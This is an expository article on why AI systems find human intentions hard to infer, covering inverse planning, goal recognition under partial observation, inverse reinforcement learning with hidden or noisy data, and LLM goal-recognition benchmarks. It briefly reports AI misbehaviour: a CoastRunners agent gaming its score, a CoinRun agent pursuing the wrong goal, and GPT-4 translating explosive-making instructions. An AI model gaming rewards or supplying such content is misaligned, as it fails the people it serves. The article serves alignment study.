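# Why Human Intentions Are Hard for AI Agents to Infer: Partial Observation, Time and Chance

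## From actions to the intention behind them

Intention inference is the task of working out what a person means to bring about from what the person does, says or approves of. People do this with one another constantly, mostly without noticing, but for a machine that has to help somebody it is a technical problem. Cognitive scientists call it inverse planning, machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers in automated planning call it goal recognition. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) gives a typical example, in which a factory worker lays out car parts for a robot to weld. The robot can wait for an order, but it would be a better partner if it could work out which stage of the assembly the worker has in mind and where the next part will go.

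Below, the actor is the person whose intention is in question, the observer is the agent (usually an AI system) that tries to infer it, and an evaluator is a person who judges an AI system's work. Inferring intentions is hard because at least one of these parties always sees only part of the situation, because intentions concern the future and change over time, and because chance can make outcomes differ from what people intended.

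Hoffman and colleagues note that in robotics, "intention" can refer to a strategy, the choice of an object or a preference. Here it has a narrower meaning, which is an outcome or course of action that a person is committed to bringing about.

### What counts as an intention

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, study how ordinary people distinguish wanting to do something from intending to do it. In their example, Brian keeps talking to his friends about marriage and writing about it in his diary, and Lisa wonders whether he only wishes to propose to her or has decided to. One clue is what the attitude is about. In a sample of text from a news database, 98% of intentions, plans and decisions were about the person who held them, compared with 63% of wants, wishes and hopes. Malle and Knobe also asked students to fill in missing verbs in sentences. When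 a speaker was serious about someone else being back by midnight, 94% chose a desire verb such as "want", but when the speaker was serious about coming back by midnight themselves, 82% chose an intention verb. Another clue is where the attitude comes in a person's reasoning. When Carl's attitude toward making a large donation followed from his desire to look generous, 97% of students wrote that he intends, plans or decides to make it, compared with 43% when he was still wondering about charities.

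These findings show how people use a concept, but they leave open what an intention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that even a person's strongest desire does not amount to an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act. Someone who intends to do something tends not to reconsider whether to do it, and starts to reason about how.

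Computer scientists expressed this idea in formal logic. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of belief and choice by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates the central definition. A person has a persistent goal that φ if the person believes φ is not yet true, has chosen that φ be true later, and will keep that choice at least until they believe either that φ has come true or that it never will. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it, directly after believing that one was about to do it. The last clause is meant to exclude accidents. In an old philosophical example, a man driving off to kill his uncle gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted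 his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill anyone in that way.

Munindar Singh noticed that under this definition, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a person cannot have the persistent goal of having done what he has just done. Creel and colleagues repair this by tying each action to an expected result. For example, a lumberjack's second chop is meant to make a deeper cut than the first. Singh also objected that a person with two intentions would have to know beforehand how to interleave every step of both plans. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises the theory for not analysing the other reasons people abandon a goal. Still, the core idea of commitment is what an observer needs, because a commitment is a much better guide than a wish to what somebody will do next.

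Some related concepts lack this element. In the planning literature, a goal is just a set of end states, such as all those in which the person holds a cup of coffee, and an observer can assign one to someone as a mere hypothesis. A preference ranks alternatives, and someone can prefer tea to coffee without intending to drink either. A reward function assigns a number to every state or step, including many that the person will never encounter. From a reward function and a model of the world, one can compute a course of action, and so get something like an intention, but inferring the reward function from the course of action is much less certain.

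People also foresee some effects of their actions without aiming at them. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a causal test for intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money without lighting the fire, he would have no reason to light it, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

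The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂ that the agent could have followed. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y held at the values it takes under π

and no smaller set has this property. The last condition matters when someone has several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and no one of these benefits would be enough to move her. All three belong to the set. The newsletter that the charity sends her does not, because the inequality holds without it. Means pass the test too: a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were sure to turn up anyway.

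*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains that the law also treats a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely, which Jeremy Bentham called oblique intent. In ordinary speech, people are even less consistent about what counts as intentional. *Has the SEE been cancelled* describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe in which large majorities agreed that a chairman had intentionally harmed the environment when the side effect was bad, but denied that he had intentionally helped it when the side effect was good. The narrow sense of intention, which excludes foreseen side effects, is more useful for a machine that is meant to help. Someone who mows the lawn at noon foresees the noise, but a helper that treated the noise as part of the purpose would try to make more of it.

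### Intentions as a target for AI systems

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, or what is good for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers six things a designer could align a system to: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. The main argument for intentions is that a system can do exactly what it was told without doing what people meant. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. In the racing game CoastRunners, a program that researchers had trained to maximise its score circled collecting points and never finished the race.

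Gabriel nevertheless doubts that alignment should end with intentions. People form intentions that are irrational, misinformed or harmful to others. A system that works at superhuman speed will also run into situations nobody has formed an intention about, and it needs sound defaults for them. Sometimes an intention refers to a further standard, as when a person asks a system to do what is best for everyone. Gabriel favours principles that let people direct a system within limits. A system built on such principles would still have to know what a person intends before deciding whether to comply.

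### A model of somebody acting

To infer intentions from actions, an observer needs a model of how intentions produce actions. The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The return is the discounted total of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

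In an MDP the actor knows the state, which people often do not. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, therefore adds signals, with a probability O(o | s′) of receiving signal o in state s′. The actor has to act on a belief state b, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. After action a and signal o the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

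The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor O corrects that prediction using the signal, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose somebody thinks the coffee is equally likely to be in the cupboard or in the drawer, and glances into the dim cupboard. If they would seem to see a coffee tin 80% of the time when it is there and 20% of the time when it is not, then seeming to see one raises their probability that the coffee is in the cupboard from 0.5 to 0.8.

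People also make slips, so a model in which they always take the best action would fail at the first wrong turn. Boltzmann-rational choice makes better actions exponentially more likely. For an actor with goal g,

π(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) ÷ Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the actor picks at random, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use the same rule with costs in place of returns, which reverses the sign, and with the actor's belief in place of the true state.

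### Inferring a goal from a few steps

Bayesian inverse planning asks, for each goal the actor might have, how probable the observed actions would be for a planner with that goal. Suppose the observer has seen the states s₀, …, sₙ and the actions a₁, …, aₙ. By the chain rule, the probability of this whole sequence for an actor with goal g is

P(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, g) × T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior P(g) and rescales so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The transition probabilities are the same whatever the goal, and so is P(s₀) if the starting point does not depend on the goal. They cancel, which leaves

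P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, g)

Imagine a long corridor with a kitchen at one end and a study at the other. Somebody stands in the middle, and the observer thinks the two destinations equally likely. Each step costs one unit. A step the wrong way leaves the person two units worse off than a step the right way, because the person has to walk back. With β = 1, someone bound for the kitchen steps towards it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and someone bound for the study does so with probability 0.12. After one step towards the kitchen, the probability that the kitchen is the goal is

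0.5 × 0.88 ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

and after two steps it is 0.88² ÷ (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98.

Two steps are very little evidence for so much confidence, and most of it comes from numbers the observer chose. If the person seldom goes to the kitchen at this hour and the prior is 0.1, the same two steps raise the probability to only 0.86. If the priors are equal again but β is 0.25, a person going to the kitchen steps toward it with probability 0.62, and the probability after two steps is 0.73. Hoffman and colleagues note that Bayesian methods are easy to interpret because their probabilities are explicit, and that for the same reason they depend heavily on the modeller's choices.

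Some evidence suggests that people reason about one another this way. Ying and colleagues had 222 online participants play a treasure hunt and excluded 16 for low scores. At each turn, a player could search or, for a smaller penalty, watch a computer-controlled player who already knew where the useful objects were. One model inferred the other player's goal by inverse planning and weighed the value of watching against the penalty for searching. Its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with their behaviour, compared with 0.80 between two halves of the human sample. On one map, people watched for 2.86 steps on average and the model for about three. When the researchers added two more characters who might be holding the object, both figures rose to seven. Overall, people watched slightly longer than the model did, perhaps because they allowed for the chance that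 the last move had been a slip. The experiment measured when people choose to watch, so it is indirect evidence about inference. The game also made inference easier, since there were only three possible goals and the observed player knew everything relevant.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The corridor example works because it grants the observer a good deal:

- The observer sees every state and every action.
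- The actor knows the true state of the world.
- The actor has a single goal, which is on the observer's list, and keeps it.
- Observer and actor both know how likely each action is to lead to each result.
- The actor chooses in the way the model supposes, with the right β.

Partial observation undermines the assumptions about what people see, and it matters whose view is incomplete. If the observer misses part of the walk, factors drop out of the product. If the actor is mistaken, and walks to a kitchen that has run out of coffee, every step is in plain view but follows from the belief b instead of the state s. The observer then has to infer goal and belief together. In the version that Ying and colleagues give, this means

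P(g, b | actions) ∝ Σₛ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the possible histories of the world and the transition probabilities no longer cancel. An evaluator's limited view causes trouble of another sort. Here the data are a person's verdicts on an AI system's work, and someone who has seen only the finished report may approve of work that a fuller view would have condemned.

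The assumption that a person has a single lasting goal becomes less reliable over time. Suppose the person in the corridor takes two steps towards the kitchen and then two towards the study. The formula multiplies 0.88² by 0.12² for either goal, so the probability of each returns to 0.5, where it was before the person moved. Anybody watching would say that the person had changed their mind or had two errands to do in order, but the formula includes neither possibility.

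The assumption of known odds matters when chance affects the outcome of an action. In the corridor, every step lands where the person aims it. Ward and colleagues borrow a different case from Ashton, in which a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. The patient dies. An observer who infers the intention from the result would conclude that the surgeon meant to kill the patient, while one who sees the decision and knows the odds would conclude that it meant to save the patient. But observers often see the result more clearly than the decision, and the odds they need to know are the ones the actor believed.

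The assumption about choice underlies all the rest, since a systematic error in an actor's choices can look just like a different goal.

### When more data does not help

More observations reduce some of these problems but not others. An intention or reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single out the true one. Identifiability is especially important in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which tries to recover a whole reward function from behaviour without starting from a list of goals. In a 2000 paper that Gabriel cites, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the basic problem "degeneracy", meaning that for any observed behaviour, many reward functions would make it optimal.

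The extreme member of that set is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns a return of zero, so whichever one the actor followed is optimal. An observer who assumes only that the actor behaves optimally can never rule out that the actor wants nothing. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice does rule it out, because a reward of zero would make all actions equally likely, and somebody who steps towards the kitchen 88% of the time does not choose that way. But the observer has only added an assumption about how people choose, without any additional data. Gabriel warns that reliable inference from behaviour may be impossible without controversial assumptions of this kind.

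Other ambiguities do no damage. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, a "potential", and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. In the corridor it amounts, roughly, to a bonus for each step closer to the kitchen and an equal penalty for each step away. Over a sequence of states, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The first term of each pair cancels the second term of the next, so over an endless sequence with γ below 1 and bounded Φ, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the actor starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best one stays the best. The Boltzmann probabilities also stay the same, because Q(s, a) changes by −Φ(s) for every action in a state. Therefore no amount of behaviour can reveal Φ. An assistant doesn't need to know Φ either, because it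 would choose the same actions with R′ as with R, even in a house with a different floor plan, provided the discount factor stays the same.

Harm arises when different explanations fit everything the observer has seen but predict different behaviour next. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained an AI agent on such levels, and it learned to run to the right, which was consistent with seeking either the coin or the end of the level. More levels of the same design could not have separated the two. When the researchers then put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. By the causal test of Ward and colleagues, getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Human behaviour is ambiguous in the same way when the situation that would distinguish the explanations does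 not arise. As Gabriel observes, choices reveal preferences only for situations people actually meet, so they reveal little about rare ones such as emergencies.

Changing the situation is a stronger method than watching, but it has its own conditions. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their definition of intention if the actor responds optimally to every change and switches course only for a definite gain. Those are demanding conditions for a person. The change may also alter what the actor believes or wants. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user's message added that the user already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had meant to teach the user to make explosives. Two explanations fit the responses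 equally well. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the message mentioned it, or it may have already made the connection and the mention led it to put caution ahead of helpfulness.

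## Gaps in what the observer sees

The corridor calculation used one factor for every step the person took, but most observers see only some of the steps. Cameras cover part of a room, logs record only some events, and people walk behind shelves. An observer that treats the visible steps as the whole sequence can find sensible behaviour baffling. If it sees someone open a drawer and next sees the same person open the same drawer again, the person must have closed it in between.

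The observer therefore has to reason about complete courses of action, including the parts nobody saw. Let τ stand for one complete execution, from the start to the goal, and let O now stand for the list of actions that the observer saw. For each goal g,

P(O | g) = Σ P(O | τ) × P(τ | g)

where the sum runs over every possible execution τ. In the simplest version, P(O | τ) is 1 if τ contains the seen actions in the right order, with any number of other actions between them, and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal, as before. The trouble is that even a small kitchen allows an enormous number of executions.

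### Comparing two plans for each goal

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replace the sum with a comparison of two plans. A planner is a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each candidate goal, it looks once for the cheapest plan that contains the seen actions in order, at cost c(g, O), and once for the cheapest plan that does not, at cost c(g, not O). Then

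P(O | g) ÷ P(not O | g) = exp(−β [c(g, O) − c(g, not O)])

Suppose a person can move up, left or right on a grid, and there are three possible destinations, one straight above the starting point and the others above it to the left and right. The person first moves up. That move fits a shortest path to any of the three, but someone going to the left or right destination could have started sideways without taking a longer route. The formula therefore favours the destination straight above, because every shortest path there starts with a move up.

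The shortcut compares only the best plan that contains O with the best plan that does not. If four plans for a goal tie for best and only one contains O, the formula gives O a probability of one half, although counting all four plans would give one quarter. The shortcut still worked well in tests. In a puzzle where an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, the true word always ranked first or tied for first when the recogniser received only 10% of the actions, though on average six words shared the top rank. With half the actions, the average fell to about two.

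This version assumes that the result of every action is certain and that the actor knows the initial state of the world, so it can't represent a person who is searching for something.

### Sampling complete executions

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), drop both assumptions. The actor now has a belief state, and the observer knows the whole model of the situation except the goal. The calculation goes as follows:

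1. For each goal g, a planner computes the expected cost of reaching g from the beliefs the actor might hold.
2. The observer simulates an actor with that goal. At each step the simulated actor picks an action by the Boltzmann rule. The program draws a signal at random with the probability the model gives it, updates the actor's belief, and continues until the actor reaches the goal.
3. The observer repeats this m times for each goal and counts the executions that contain the seen actions in order. If there are m_O of them, P(O | g) is approximately m_O ÷ m.
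4. It combines these estimates with the priors by Bayes' rule.

The observer does not need to know what the actor saw, because the simulation fills that in too.

In their example, a person is looking for only item A, only item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The probabilities that item A is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. For item B they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Someone who looks into the right drawer overlooks the item 20% of the time, but never sees an item that isn't there. The observer sees the person open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, and may have missed other actions. The method gives a probability of 0.53 that the person wants only A, 0.31 only B, and 0.16 both.

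Opening drawer 1 first already points to A, since B is probably elsewhere. To see what the return adds, one can apply the belief update from the previous section to a person who looks into drawer 1 and then drawer 2 and finds nothing:

| | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A, at the start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Item A, after a failed look in drawer 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Item A, after failed looks in drawers 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
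| Item B, at the start | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Item B, after failed looks in drawers 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

After two failed searches, drawer 1 is again the most likely place for A, so someone looking for A should go back to it, while someone looking for B should try drawer 3. Returning to drawer 1 therefore suggests that the person wants A, but only because the observer allows for oversights. If people never overlooked anything, someone looking for A would have found it by the second drawer.

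Still, the evidence for A is modest. Since A and B had equal priors, the posteriors imply that the observed actions are only about 1.7 times as likely for someone who wants A as for someone who wants B. A person looking for B may have made a poor choice, or may have opened drawer 3 without the observer seeing it.

Ramírez and Geffner report results for this problem and two others. In an office, the actor wants to print an article, get coffee or do both, and the printer may jam or run out of paper. In a kitchen, the actor wants to cook one of five dishes and has to search two cupboards for the ingredients. The recogniser saw a random 30%, 50% or 70% of the actions and drew 10,000 samples for each goal. In the office, it always ranked the true goal at the top. In the kitchen, it did so 73% of the time when it saw 30% of the actions and 95% of the time when it saw 70%. In the drawers problem,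 those rates were 77% and 93%. Random guessing would be right a fifth of the time in the kitchen and a third of the time in the other two problems.

These tests show that the inference works when the model is right. The recogniser used the same planner and model that generated the behaviour, so the results don't show how well it would infer people's goals. Ramírez and Geffner leave the case where actor and observer have different models to future work. Sampling also handles unusual behaviour poorly, because the estimate is zero for every goal if no sampled execution contains the observed actions.

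### When the gaps depend on the goal

So far, an action that the observer did not see counts neither for nor against any goal, but often it should count. Ramírez and Geffner suggest marking some actions as ones the observer could not have missed. If drawer 3 squeaks loudly and the observer heard nothing, every sampled execution in which the person opens drawer 3 is left out of the count, which would lower the probability of B.

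Ignoring gaps in what the observer sees can bias the result. Suppose that over 100 evenings a person walks down the corridor to the kitchen 60 times and to the study 40 times. A camera records all 40 trips to the study, but an open door blocks its view of two in three trips to the kitchen, so it records only 20 of those. An observer that ignores the missing trips concludes that the person prefers the study by two to one, and after 1,000 evenings it would be more confident in the same conclusion. If the door had blocked half the trips to each room, the camera would have recorded fewer trips overall, 30 to the kitchen and 20 to the study, but in the right proportion.

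An observer that knows how often the camera misses each kind of trip can correct for it, here by multiplying the 20 kitchen trips by three. But it can't work out those miss rates from the recordings alone. If p is the share of trips that go to the kitchen, and the camera catches a fraction v of kitchen trips and a fraction w of study trips, the recordings show only p × v and (1 − p) × w. A strong preference for the kitchen with a poor view of it can produce the same footage as a weak preference with a good view. To tell them apart, the observer needs other information, such as where the door stands.

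### Hidden steps in inverse reinforcement learning

The same problem arises in IRL, where methods commonly write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

where each feature φ is 1 if a step has a certain property, such as putting a red ball in the left bin, and 0 if it does not. A common approach looks for weights θ under which a simulated actor would show each feature as often as the real one did. Many patterns of behaviour can match the same counts, so it chooses the one with maximum entropy, which favours no execution more than the counts require. When steps are out of sight, the counts are incomplete.

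One response is to leave out the hidden steps. In Bogert and Doshi's *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (2014), a robot has to slip past two patrolling robots after watching them from a spot where it can see only part of their route. Bogert and Doshi compare predicted and observed feature counts only in the visible part. This avoids treating an unseen event as one that never happened, but they acknowledge that it leaves the problem under-constrained. If a feature occurs only out of sight, there is no observed count to match, so its weight could be almost anything.

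Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (2016), average over the hidden steps instead. Let Y be the visible part of an execution and Z a possible hidden part. Expectation-maximisation starts with random weights and alternates between two steps. With the current weights, it computes how probable each Z is given Y, and takes the average feature counts over all these completions:

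average count of feature k = Σ P(Z | Y, θ) × (count of feature k in Y and Z together)

It then fits new weights to those averages as if they were real observations, and repeats until the weights stop changing. The answer can depend on the starting point, so Bogert and colleagues run the procedure several times and keep the result with the highest entropy.

Expectation-maximisation was tested in a simulation in which a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid with forest over some of the squares. A standard method that dropped the hidden steps still made substantial errors after 50 observed journeys, while the errors of expectation-maximisation and the 2014 approach fell to zero. But the 2014 approach needs the same squares to be out of sight every time, so when the forest cover changed from one journey to the next, only expectation-maximisation could use the data.

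In a second experiment, a real person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half of the balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip, but the cameras could not record how hard the person squeezed. Each method learned a reward function from this one demonstration, and a robot arm then did the sorting. The arm damaged 11 balls when the method ignored the hidden grip. With the 2014 approach, it damaged five and dropped three. With expectation-maximisation, it damaged none and dropped one, the same result as when the researchers told the algorithm which grip the person had used.

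The observer could infer the grip because people take slightly longer to pick up a ball gently, and the recordings included the time each action took. If both grips had taken equally long, the visible data would have been identical, and more demonstrations would not have helped. Even with the timing, the learned weight for handling one kind of clay ball gently was only 0.011, just enough to produce the right behaviour. The weight for the other kind was 0.37.

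Misread steps call for a model of the sensor. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, return to the patrol problem, but here the watching robot often has to rely on a microphone. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a reading indicates roughly where the patroller is, and a change in loudness indicates which way it is moving. A simple method would pick the likeliest position and action for each moment separately. That can yield a path no robot could follow, with the patroller at one end of the hallway and then suddenly at the other. Shahryari and Doshi instead assign a probability to each whole path, given by

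P(path | sounds) ∝ P(sounds | path) × P(path)

where the last factor includes what the patroller can do and what it would probably choose to do. There are too many paths to list, so they sample them. With physical robots, the intruder got past the patroller in seven runs out of ten, compared with four out of ten using the likeliest reading at each moment and one out of ten when it set off at a random time. A difference between seven and four in ten runs could easily be luck, but their simulations point the same way, and the advantage there grew with the noise.

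*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes another way to deal with noise, which is to assume that people act similarly in similar states. Clear readings can then correct unclear ones from nearby states, but this takes a lot of computation.

Gaps and noise often come together. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2022), Suresh and Doshi had a robot learn from 12 recordings of a person picking blemished onions off a conveyor belt. Passers-by sometimes blocked the camera, and about 30% of the vision software's readings were wrong. Instead of using maximum entropy, their method looks for the weights that are most probable given a prior and the visible record. It sums over the possible hidden steps, and shortens the sum by searching forwards from the last visible step before a gap and backwards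 from the first one after it, keeping only what both searches reach. When the robot then sorted 50 artificial onions, it threw out 25, of which 23 were blemished, and missed seven blemished ones. With a version of expectation-maximisation that also modelled the noise, it threw out 26, of which 16 were blemished, and missed nine.

All of these methods require the observer to know in advance which parts of the record are missing, how often its sensors err, and how actions lead to results. The evidence comes largely from a few small tasks and one research group, since Prashant Doshi co-wrote all four papers that test the methods here.

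### Language models as goal recognisers

A large language model is trained on text about many human activities, so it might fill the gaps without an explicit planner. In May 2026, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* on four standard planning problems: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck and moving containers in a dockyard. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples or extra training. Each prompt contained the rules of the problem, the starting state, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and between 10% and 100% of the actor's actions in order. The model had to give each goal a probability, name the most likely goal or goals, and then explain its answer.

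The baseline was a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear among the observed actions. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named as most likely.

| Actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
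| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark program when evidence is scarce. But with 10% of the actions observed, it named almost five goals per problem on average, while the landmark program named 1.3. If each correct answer counts for less the more goals it includes, the landmark program leads by 39% to 28%. Naming several goals isn't necessarily a fault, because an observer who has seen only a tenth of the actions should often be undecided. The planner that Ramírez and Geffner used in 2010 also left about six of 20 words tied at this stage.

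GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on prior knowledge of such problems rather than combining the new evidence. GPT-5.4, the most advanced OpenAI model when they ran the tests, improved but stayed well behind the much smaller GPT-OSS.

Part of the explanation may be how much each model wrote before answering. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt also asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to give its probabilities before writing out any reasoning. But length alone is not enough, since Qwen wrote the most and often returned no usable answer.

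The prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing. A sequence with gaps can look impossible, for example when someone puts down a block they never picked up. In one such case Qwen labeled the actions impossible and stopped, and GPT-OSS once gave all goals the same probability for a similar reason. In other cases GPT-OSS mistook an intermediate state for the final one. The low scores at 10% and 30% are therefore partly due to this missing instruction. They are a poor guide to how well a language model could do if told about the gaps, or to how well newer models would do.

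### Intentions from screens and phones

Those tests supply a list of goals and a clean record of named actions, but an assistant watching someone use a computer has neither. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) points out that the screen coordinates of a click don't by themselves show what the user wants. It therefore pairs each click with the screenshots taken before and after it. From these, a vision model works out what the user did, to which document and in which program. A language model then groups these events into activities, to which it makes sense to assign a purpose.

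Screenshots miss what happens between them. *Deep Personalization* (2026) gives a model a few distinct frames with their timestamps so that it can tell whether the user is making progress or is stuck. It instructs the model to describe the screen and infer the user's immediate intention without yet deciding whether to help. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) processes screenshots in groups of ten and starts a new section of the record after any break of three hours or more, to avoid mixing unrelated activities. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) goes over a recording several times, alternating between labeling what the user is doing and why. Each pass uses the earlier labels as context, which is meant to reduce invented details and confusion about when things happened. *SERUM* evaluates the labels by how well they predict the labels that follow, which is a useful check on consistency,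 although consistent labels can still be wrong about the user's intentions.

A better check is to ask the users. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from the phone records of 90 people who briefly noted what they were trying to do whenever they switched apps. A typical intention is to order a latte without ice through a particular delivery app. The researchers then used language models to generate many more examples, for a total of 72,511 intentions and over 700,000 actions. Training on this data raised accuracy by 32 percentage points at working out the intention behind recorded actions, but by only about 10 at predicting the next intention. Asking at every app switch can overcount intentions, since somebody who compares prices in three apps has one intention but may record three.

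A model can predict what help a user needs much more accurately when it is given the user's intention. *GUIDE* (2026) tests models on recordings of people using software for open-ended tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored 65% at identifying the user's intention from the video. Its score for predicting what help the user needed was 50% with the video alone, 54% with a description of the user's behaviour added, and 79% with the intention added as well.

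Even a complete screen recording leaves out phone calls, paper notes and whatever the person does on another device, and these gaps can depend on the person's goal, just as the camera's did. Someone who does all their banking on a phone will seem uninterested in money to an assistant on their laptop. The records that Yan and colleagues used have a similar gap, because the phone manufacturer removed private and harmful content before sharing them and the participants knew that researchers would study their intentions. Things people would rather keep to themselves are therefore likely to be rarer in the data than in life, and collecting more data in the same way would not change that.

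## Actions guided by incomplete or false beliefs

An observer with a perfect record of what somebody did can still misread their intentions, because people act on beliefs that may be incomplete or false. A woman who walks past café A may dislike it, or she may not know it is there. Her action depends on both what she wants and what she believes, so an observer who is wrong about one will usually be wrong about the other.

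Suppose she is equally likely to prefer café A or café B, and equally likely to know or not know about A. If she knows about A and prefers it, she still passes it 10% of the time, perhaps because she is in a hurry. Otherwise, she passes it 90% of the time.

| | Before | Chance of passing A | After she passes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, knows about it | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Prefers A, doesn't know about it | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
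| Prefers B, knows about A | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Prefers B, doesn't know about A | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

If observers assume she knows about A, they compare only the first and third rows and give B a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If they allow for the possibility that she doesn't know about A, they use all four rows and give B a probability of only 0.64.

The two observers disagree more the longer they watch her. After she has passed A three times, the first is 99.9% sure that she prefers B. The second is never more than two thirds sure, however often she passes A, as long as she doesn't discover A in the meantime. This is because she behaves the same way in three of the four rows, and she prefers B in two of those three.

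### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, cognitive scientists proposed a computational account of how people infer beliefs and desires jointly. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed the idea further and tested it in detail. Their observer models the whole route from the world to the action. Let s be the true situation, o what the actor sees, b₀ and b₁ the actor's beliefs before and after seeing it, and R how much the actor values each outcome. For a single action a,

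P(s, o, b₀, b₁, R | a) ∝ P(s, b₀, R) × P(o | s) × P(b₁ | b₀, o) × π(a | b₁, R)

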